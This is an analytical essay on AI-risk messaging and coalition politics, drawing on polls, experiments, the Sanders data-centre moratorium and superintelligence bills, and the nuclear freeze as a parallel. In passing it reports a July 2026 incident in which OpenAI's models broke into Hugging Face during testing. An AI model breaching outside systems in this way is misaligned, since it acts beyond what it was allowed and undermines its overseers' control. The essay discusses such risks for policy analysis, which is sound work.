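
An advertisement or sponsored video can make people worry more about AI, agree with a rule, rank AI above other problems, or take action, such as signing a petition. Campaigners often cite evidence of one of these effects as if it were evidence of another.

American surveys suggest that a warning about AI can win majority agreement even when most people worry little about AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of people agreed with the Center for AI Safety that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. People could agree without choosing between AI and other causes, but 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, often mentioning climate change. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that in early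 2025, 37% of American adults worried about AI "only a little bit" and 19% didn't worry at all.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction from any cause. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but participants thought the chance would have to be higher before prevention became the top priority.

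### Does talk of extinction distract people from other harms?

Some critics of the 2023 pause letter argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

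Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. The headlines about existential risk modestly raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely.

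The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. A handful of headlines about existential risk therefore seems unlikely to distract people much from immediate harms, though years of news coverage might work differently. The researchers also measured petition signing and support for AI policies, but they report only the ratings in their main article.

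Even if talk of extinction doesn't distract ordinary readers, it could still distract governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people treating AI as human, notes that the experiments don't show how such talk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to study budgets and agendas rather than survey answers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of the claim, that extinction talk distracts by increasing hype and investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, which may itself have made more people worry about extinction.

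### Do the argument and the messenger matter?

A plain account of extinction risk can change minds, at least in an interested audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after a talk at Harvard in March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

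Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, none of whom lowered their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The study had no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. It is reasonable evidence of how an hour's discussion can affect curious newcomers, but little evidence of how a stranger would react to a poster.

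A message's tone may also affect support. An experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fearful and hopeful messages about existential risk. Fearful messages raised people's estimates of the danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made people think regulation would work. The best tone may therefore depend on which policy a campaign wants.

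Researchers have tested messengers much less than messages. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Most read a short text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. The texts about harms raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on a scale from -100 to 100. The control group already averaged 42.

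Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges. The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. A complaint about electricity can apparently make people more pessimistic about AI in general, though that is very different from believing that AI could escape human control.

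Broad coalitions depend heavily on the idea that pastors, union leaders and bereaved parents can persuade people whom AI researchers can't. Pastors and union leaders already have the trust of their congregations and members, and bereaved parents can describe the harm from experience, while scientists and journalists are strangers passing on facts. No experiment on AI risk seems to have tested this idea. The closest recent work is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). It found in two experiments that appeals to expert agreement increased support for beneficial AI, but those appeals weren't meant to increase support for restrictions on dangerous systems.

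### The case for talking about jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against leading with warnings about extinction. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety, and all four take existential risk seriously. They argue that politicians respond to problems voters rank highly, and that years of warnings about extinction have not made AI a higher priority for voters. They therefore recommend that campaigners start with harms people recognise from their own lives, then use the resulting pressure to push for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

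They describe three psychological barriers to the extinction message:

- Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or avoid it.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage most easily with information they can connect to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

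Trippenbach and colleagues infer these barriers from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI. Nuclear war is a counterexample, because films and campaigns about mass death did change opinion and policy. The researchers reply that people in 1983 still remembered the Second World War. Those memories help explain why nuclear war felt real to people, but not why the fear of death didn't make them look away.

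An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and respondents chose the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk scored lowest, below inequality and mental health. The study's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme across all demographics, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

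This method ranks the six themes, so one has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. The researchers had no control group, and they asked people what would make them act rather than observing what they did. Their own focus groups also give reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore lead more people to retrain than to contact their representative.

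Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur. Environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

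The trial supports Trippenbach and colleagues' findings on extinction but is less encouraging about jobs. The environment did best in the trial, but they had not included it among their themes. An index like this ranks the harms but doesn't measure how many more people would act after reading about one instead of another. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which messages produced the signatures.

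The essay also compares a London march in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. It presents the march as a test of the extinction message. But PauseAI UK, which helped organise the march, reports that half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group focused on AI's existing harms. Signing a petition is also much easier than marching, and small-town residents have a better chance of stopping a local data centre than of stopping OpenAI.

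All this research is recent and fairly small. Social Change Lab wrote in its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. Climate campaigners have far more evidence. In a single study, a Stanford laboratory tested 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 Americans, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

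### What do people worry about most?

Surveys differ on which AI risks worry people most, partly because they offer people different lists of worries. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its report, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), puts AI replacing human relationships (60%) slightly ahead of mass unemployment (57%). Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, asked about 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came top, and that political views had no significant effect on overall concern. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects by May 2026.

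These results don't mean that voters put AI first. In Seismic's survey, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Zhang and Johnson report higher concern in *AI becomes a top global concern*, which covers a 2026 poll by Public First (the British research firm, not the American campaign network). Just over a third of its 18,000 respondents in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. AI may have become a higher priority between the two surveys, but asking about the next five years also favours a technology that people expect to keep advancing.

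The entrepreneur's essay cites Seismic's five-country survey for a more surprising claim, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Seismic's announcement of the survey gives no figure for loss of control, and the only 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60%.

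Seismic carried out its survey in a single month, so it would have needed an earlier poll to measure a two-year fall. That poll may have asked a different question or covered different countries. Campaigners shouldn't treat the two numbers as a trend unless someone produces the wording and samples behind both. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' general worry about AI rose between 2023 and 2025, but this is different from fear of losing control.

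### Did the Hugging Face breach change the picture?

Most of this research came before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held that July and August. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk.

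The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July seemed plausible in August.

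Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which helps to explain the change. Until that summer, the only good examples of loss of control came from films, and the breach gave campaigners a real one. This weakens the advice to avoid the subject, because their messages can now begin with something that happened. But participants did not know about the breach, which suggests that news coverage alone had not persuaded many people.

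Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, such as dropping the argument that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the effect of the breach can't be separated from those changes. The November exit poll doesn't help isolate that effect either, because it combined AI with data centres.

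The July groups produced another result that matters at least as much for policy. Participants supported all six of the measures Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory incident reports;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- stronger export controls on AI chips;
- state AI laws if Congress does nothing;
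- more say for citizens over data centres.

Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

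### Should campaigns lead with concrete harms?

The evidence favours starting with concrete harms when campaigning for moderate rules, because people respond more readily to such harms. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to independent audits, testing before release and legal liability, which could also apply to frontier models. They admit that the same anger might produce only age limits for chatbots.

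A campaign for a pause or a ban has a harder task. None of Engagious's six measures would stop companies from developing more powerful models, so the support it found may not extend to a pause or a ban. A voter whose main worry is her electricity bill could be satisfied if the data centre moved to another county. At some point the campaign has to explain why a model might be dangerous before anyone has used it. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that doing so would not greatly reduce the public's concern about other harms.

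The right message also depends on the audience. The same essay that advises against leading with extinction in public praises ControlAI for using catastrophic risk to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. Legislators in private meetings, much like Soares's audience at Harvard, have time to hear the whole argument and ask questions. Campaigners also have reason to be candid about their aims. Some child-safety groups left OpenAI's coalition when they discovered who was behind it, and people recruited to protect children could react the same way if they later learned that the organisers mainly wanted to stop superintelligence.

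Engagious recommends combining the two approaches. Its script starts with jobs, children and data centres, moves to the Hugging Face breach, then raises catastrophe and ends with specific rules. This order makes sense for a campaign that wants audits and, eventually, limits on frontier development, but Engagious doesn't report trying any other.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear the same account of the breach from a pastor, a union leader, a bereaved parent or an AI researcher. Researchers would then ask participants about a pause as well as milder rules, and check weeks later whether they had contacted a legislator. The experiment would also need a strong opposing message, such as one about delayed medical treatments or competition with China. Engagious did test an optimistic script against its own, but described the optimistic one as full of weak arguments.

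## Does a broad coalition weaken the core safety argument?

A campaign that opens with jobs, children or data centres may win supporters who never go on to consider the risk of losing control of AI. AI safety advocates disagree about how much this matters. Those who object fear dilution, meaning that the core safety argument, or the policies that follow from it, will weaken or disappear as a coalition takes on other aims. The argument and the policies don't always weaken together. For example, a senator could quote warnings of extinction in a bill that only affects electricity prices, or support a strict limit on frontier AI purely to protect jobs.

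### How a coalition could lose the argument

Leicht makes the most detailed case against a popular movement. He begins by arguing that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, and that the best candidates change with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in training, he thinks its demand would now be unworkable. That is too strong for the threshold, which the EU still uses, although it does miss the capability developers can add by giving a model more computing power after training. Specialists can switch to a better proposal quickly, but people who joined a mass movement for the old one may see the switch as betrayal.

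His comparison is with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy. They didn't move on together to another cause, and the UK Independence Party did badly in the years after the referendum. AI safety advocates don't agree on any demand that large. The measures they do agree on, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, are too modest to mobilise large numbers of people.

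Progress is also hard to see. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone accepted road deaths as the measure of success. Extinction risk has no such count, and some apparent victories could make things worse. If companies stopped releasing their strongest models but kept using them internally, the public would see fewer dangerous models, but outsiders would know less about them. Since Leicht made this argument in September 2025, campaigners have gained real incidents to point to, some of which California requires developers to report. But a rise in reports could mean either more danger or better reporting.

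Leicht also argues that legislators who hear only that people want AI regulation can satisfy the public with a law that does nothing about loss of control. Environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more members than safety groups, so he expects them to win when the coalition can't get everything it wants. Transformer, which quotes him on this, calls traditional safety concerns a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

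Finally, Leicht fears that a movement's excesses will discredit experts. Few people know much about AI safety, so an ugly protest could become the main thing they know about it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes two such incidents. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

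These incidents support Leicht's worry about reputation but not his worry about breadth. Sherman's main concern is extinction, and the arrested man had written about it too. No union or church brought either of them into the debate, and a movement that admitted only people worried about extinction could have suffered the same damage.

Allies may also use the same word for different things. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on data centres in March 2026, Sanders spoke of "the future of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society" after listing surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills (Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Vague wording helped the Pro-Human AI Declaration gather signatures, but drafting a law requires choosing one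 meaning, and the partner with the most votes will probably decide which.

A further risk is that one party adopts the cause and the other rejects it. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 demonstrators at American anti-war protests between 2007 and 2009, and concluded that many Democrats stopped coming once their party had won, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. If AI safety became a Democratic cause, it could lose supporters in the same way after a Democratic president takes office. Before then, it could struggle to get laws passed, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. A reader commenting under the Transformer article warned that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing administration, and recalled that Trump's supporters had helped to stop a Republican senator's plan to sell public land.

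### The case for joining larger groups

Alex McCoy, who led work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Leicht's caution amounts to staying out of politics. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape what it passes. Safety advocates who stay away will find their concerns left out. He doesn't think persuasion alone can match the industry's money and influence. He wants safety groups to ally with people AI has already harmed, because he expects those people to fight hardest.

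Turnout at the safety movement's own protests supports his argument. Stop the AI Race, a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city with a long history of protest. Surveys that rank extinction low among people's worries about AI also support his argument. Transformer concludes that campaigners on existential risk may have to join with other causes to get it on the agenda at all.

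Sherman, who now runs two groups that warn the public about extinction, talks about taking "side roads" to the destination. He imagines a family in Ohio whose father is uneasy about AI at his office. A company is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the family's teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would start with all of those worries, and would rather have neighbours explain the danger than strangers from San Francisco. PauseAI makes a different case for going to the public. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has argued since 2023 that outsiders can openly demand a pause when people inside companies and ministries can't, and that this makes it easier for the insiders to advance milder proposals.

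McCoy connects present and future harms through concentrated power. He sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of the power of a group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. Transformer goes further and calls loss of control a natural extension of power concentration and job displacement.

Another reader objected that loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers, which is not an extension of job loss. The objection is correct that the mechanisms differ, since obedient AI can still replace workers, and a government laboratory with excellent democratic oversight could lose control of a model.

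But the core safety argument also has a political half, about why companies would build such systems despite the danger and why nobody stops them. McCoy's account fits that half well. A public authority strong enough to refuse a data centre or a mass layoff is closer to being able to refuse a training run. The alliance therefore makes most sense for demands about who decides, such as licensing and outside inspection. It gives partners much less reason to care about the technical conditions for granting a licence, where a bad compromise would do the most damage.

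Leicht and McCoy both want artists, workers and young people to campaign on AI, so they disagree less than it seems. Leicht wants them to do so in separate organisations that nobody could mistake for a safety movement, while McCoy wants them allied. McCoy's own organisation found that hard, because it had little place for a head of its left coalition after it turned to conservatives that spring.

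### Two bills from the same senator

Sanders was the lead Senate sponsor of two 2026 bills that offer a fair test of both sides. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on March 25, with Ocasio-Cortez as his House partner. Her version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated June. He followed in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, alongside Representative Greg Casar.

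The sponsors announced the second bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23, though reports disagree about the introduction date. MeriTalk (2026) wrote that Sanders introduced it on September 3, but that day his office promised only "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23 after announcing it earlier in the month.

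The summary that Sanders and Casar first issued defined superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By September 23, the definition had changed to systems that exceed human abilities across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. AI that only equals people would no longer meet the first of these two criteria.

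| | Data centre moratorium | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | No single definition; lists job loss, surveillance, electricity use and extinction | AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| What it would stop | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence, permanently; advanced AI development, temporarily |
| What would end the pause | New laws on product approval, jobs, wealth, electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union work | A federal department with safety rules and a process for reviewing models |
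| Supporters | Progressive campaign groups, such as Demand Progress | Individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind; Food & Water Watch |

The moratorium bill looks much as Leicht would have predicted. It opens with ten warnings, mostly from technology executives. Six are about AI replacing human work, and only one, from Geoffrey Hinton, gives a probability of human extinction. While the moratorium lasted, the energy secretary would have to report every quarter on 11 subjects for each AI data centre, including water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. The list does not include which models a company trains there or what those models can do.

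One condition for ending the moratorium does concern safety. Congress would have to pass a law under which the government reviews AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". But the bill doesn't define "safe". It also requires review only before release, so Congress could meet this condition without regulating accidents that happen during testing, such as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

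The moratorium would be stricter in practice than its reasoning suggests. Developers could keep training models in their existing data centres, but they could not expand or upgrade them. They would also struggle to move abroad, because the bill bans exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, and few countries are likely to have them on all the same subjects. A senator who cared only about electricity prices could therefore vote for one of the tightest limits on frontier AI proposed in Congress. But the moratorium is easy to bargain away because the argument for it is spread across several concerns, and a promise to protect household bills might satisfy many of its supporters.

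By contrast, the sponsors' summaries of the superintelligence ban contain no conditions on jobs, electricity or the environment. The bill would apply during development as well as after release, and companies would have to submit plans before starting development. It would also outlaw systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions.

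That breadth loses the bill support. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that one trait the bill covers is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves say today's models can do. On that reading the bill would ban products already on sale, though Casar told reporters it would not pause all AI. Gary Marcus, who has wanted a federal AI agency since 2023, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary, but he rejected a permanent ban by one country alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but asked for something "more measured".

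The two lists of supporters hardly overlap. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* names four national groups campaigning for the moratorium, all general progressive organisations. The endorsements of the ban reported by the Los Angeles Times came from people inside the AI industry. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was an existential catastrophe. These supporters know the technology well but have no members to bring to the polls, which McCoy would see as the problem.

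Sanders's shift toward the core safety argument counts against the strongest form of the dilution thesis. When he first endorsed a moratorium in December 2025, he cited the unregulated growth of AI and its effects on employment and children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Nine months later he was sponsoring a bill almost entirely about catastrophe. Working with groups that cared about jobs and electricity didn't stop him from adopting the core safety argument, and may have given him an audience for it. But he had also met researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in February, and the Hugging Face breach came in July, so little of the shift can be credited to the coalition.

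Not all of his allies have followed. On November 17, leading and newly elected House Democrats renewed the call for a moratorium. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) attributed the backlash against data centres to their effect on energy costs and the environment. That month Casar instead moved towards a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. In December Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, so the narrowest and most technical of these proposals now has a union leader's support.

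Neither bill has much chance of passing soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman said it would hand the lead in AI to China. The ban faces a president who says he wants to encourage superintelligence. The two bills therefore show what sponsors put into a bill and who backs it, but not what would survive negotiation, where Leicht expects most of the damage.

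The moratorium also divides the unions it is meant to help. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers taking opposite sides. To win over construction unions, the bill would require union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships at any data centre built afterwards, but it would first stop the work they have now. Environmental groups faced the same difficulty over the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which would have employed members of the Laborers' International Union. The union left the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmentalists, in 2012 because some of its partners there opposed the pipeline.

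### What happened to the nuclear freeze?

Sanders told the Associated Press that limits on AI would need the kind of agreement that Ronald Reagan reached with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons. The American campaign that preceded that agreement is a good parallel because a broad coalition formed around a technical demand meant to prevent catastrophe. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Churches, unions, doctors and town meetings took up the idea. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That November, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze approved it.

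The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. The resolution was nonbinding, and members had added an amendment that would cancel the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a set period. Later that month, the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile, with support from members who had just voted for the freeze. The Senate set the resolution aside in October.

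The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that the freeze became vaguer as it became more popular, until politicians could endorse it as little more than a wish for arms control. This differs somewhat from the dilution Leicht describes, because no larger partner replaced the freeze with its own cause. The campaign kept its one clear demand, but politicians still emptied it of content. A broad AI coalition should probably worry at least as much about legislators who accept its slogan as about partners with other priorities.

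The movement may still have made nuclear war less likely. Reagan opposed the freeze but returned to arms talks, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Jeffrey Knopf, who studied several decades of American arms control, found that public pressure had helped persuade presidents to negotiate. Other historians give more credit to Gorbachev, or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. If Knopf is right, a coalition can change policy even when its bill fails.

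The comparison with AI fails in several ways. People knew what a nuclear bomb did, while the core safety argument still rests partly on a forecast. Governments owned the weapons, whereas private companies own frontier models and sell access to people who find them useful. Governments could also count missile silos by satellite, but they can't count dangerous AI abilities that way. The data centre moratorium would be easier to verify than the ban on superintelligence, since an inspector can see whether a company is constructing a building.

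### Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones?

Leicht's worry about experts losing credibility concerns the harmful side of the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's more extreme groups do to its moderate ones. The public may blame moderates for the extremists' behaviour, or it may find moderates more reasonable by comparison, which Elmore is counting on.

The classic study favours the second possibility. Herbert Haines (1984) found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose between 1957 and 1970 as radical groups became prominent. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about animal rights or climate groups and supported a moderate group more when a more radical one was also active. Radical tactics, such as damaging property, produced this effect, but a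 radical agenda did not.

Research outside the laboratory is mixed. Social Change Lab and academic colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests in 1968 had moved enough white voters towards the Republicans to help Richard Nixon win the presidency. Radical tactics can apparently bring money and sympathy to moderate groups while causing their side to lose an election.

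The experiments are less encouraging for AI than they first appear. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a radical demand made by conventional means, so it may do little to make audits and incident reports look moderate. PauseAI also makes drastic demands, but its tactics are peaceful. Some of the tactics that worked in the experiments are ones no responsible safety group would want to use, and PauseAI rightly rejects violence regardless of its effect on any group's popularity.

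Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates if the public clearly distinguishes the two. He doubts it will do so in AI safety, where the same funders often support both. His doubt is a reasonable inference from the research, but nobody seems to have tested whether people can tell PauseAI from the Center for AI Safety, or whether they care who funds either.

### How could a coalition keep its safety demands?

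Leicht's model for separate organisations is Encode, a youth group that made progress by campaigning against sexual images of children. A group like that has less to lose if another group embarrasses itself, and nobody can take over its agenda by joining a larger movement. The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 is good evidence for this approach, because unions, governors and child-safety groups each objected for their own reasons. The weakness is that legislators can settle with separate groups one at a time, as supporters of preemption have already tried to do by exempting child-safety laws.

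Another approach is to unite everyone behind a single demand, as the Future of Life Institute did with its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Nella Van Dyke's study of student protest at nine American colleges between 1930 and 1990 suggests this is easiest when a large threat affects every group, because that is when groups from different movements tended to protest together. Preemption is more clearly a shared threat than superintelligence, since every partner can name a state law it would lose. The freeze shows that a single demand can draw large protests and win referendums, but also that it needs precise terms. Casar's slogan "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) is not yet precise. Reason found that the September bill uses the full phrase once and never defines it.

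A coalition could also agree on a safety clause that no partner may trade away. The moratorium bill has a version of this, because all of its conditions must be met before the moratorium ends. A law that only capped electricity bills would not be enough. In practice the protection is weak, since any later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law.

A promise between partners might be stronger, but it works only if they would prefer no law to a law without the clause. California's experience suggests that few would. The service employees' union and safety groups supported SB 53 even though it lacked SB 1047's rule against risky releases, with good reason, since the alternative was probably another veto. No AI coalition seems to have seriously tested such a promise.

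Having partners on both the right and the left offers some protection against AI safety becoming one party's cause. The evidence here is better, because the 2025 ban failed only after Republicans turned against it. Conservatives may also accept more of the safety argument than their votes suggest. A column in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* said the dangers Sanders and Casar identified deserved to be taken seriously, then attacked the proposed federal department as a source of political abuse. A bill that relied on courts or existing agencies might put off fewer such conservatives. But Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted their bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party won Congress, which is unlikely to help recruit Republicans.

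PauseAI works alongside groups with other concerns but keeps its core argument in view by repeatedly giving extinction risk as the reason for a pause. The experiments with news headlines suggest that this need not drive partners' supporters away, though other research found that extinction risk does little to make people act. Nobody has measured whether people drawn in by present harms become more worried about extinction.
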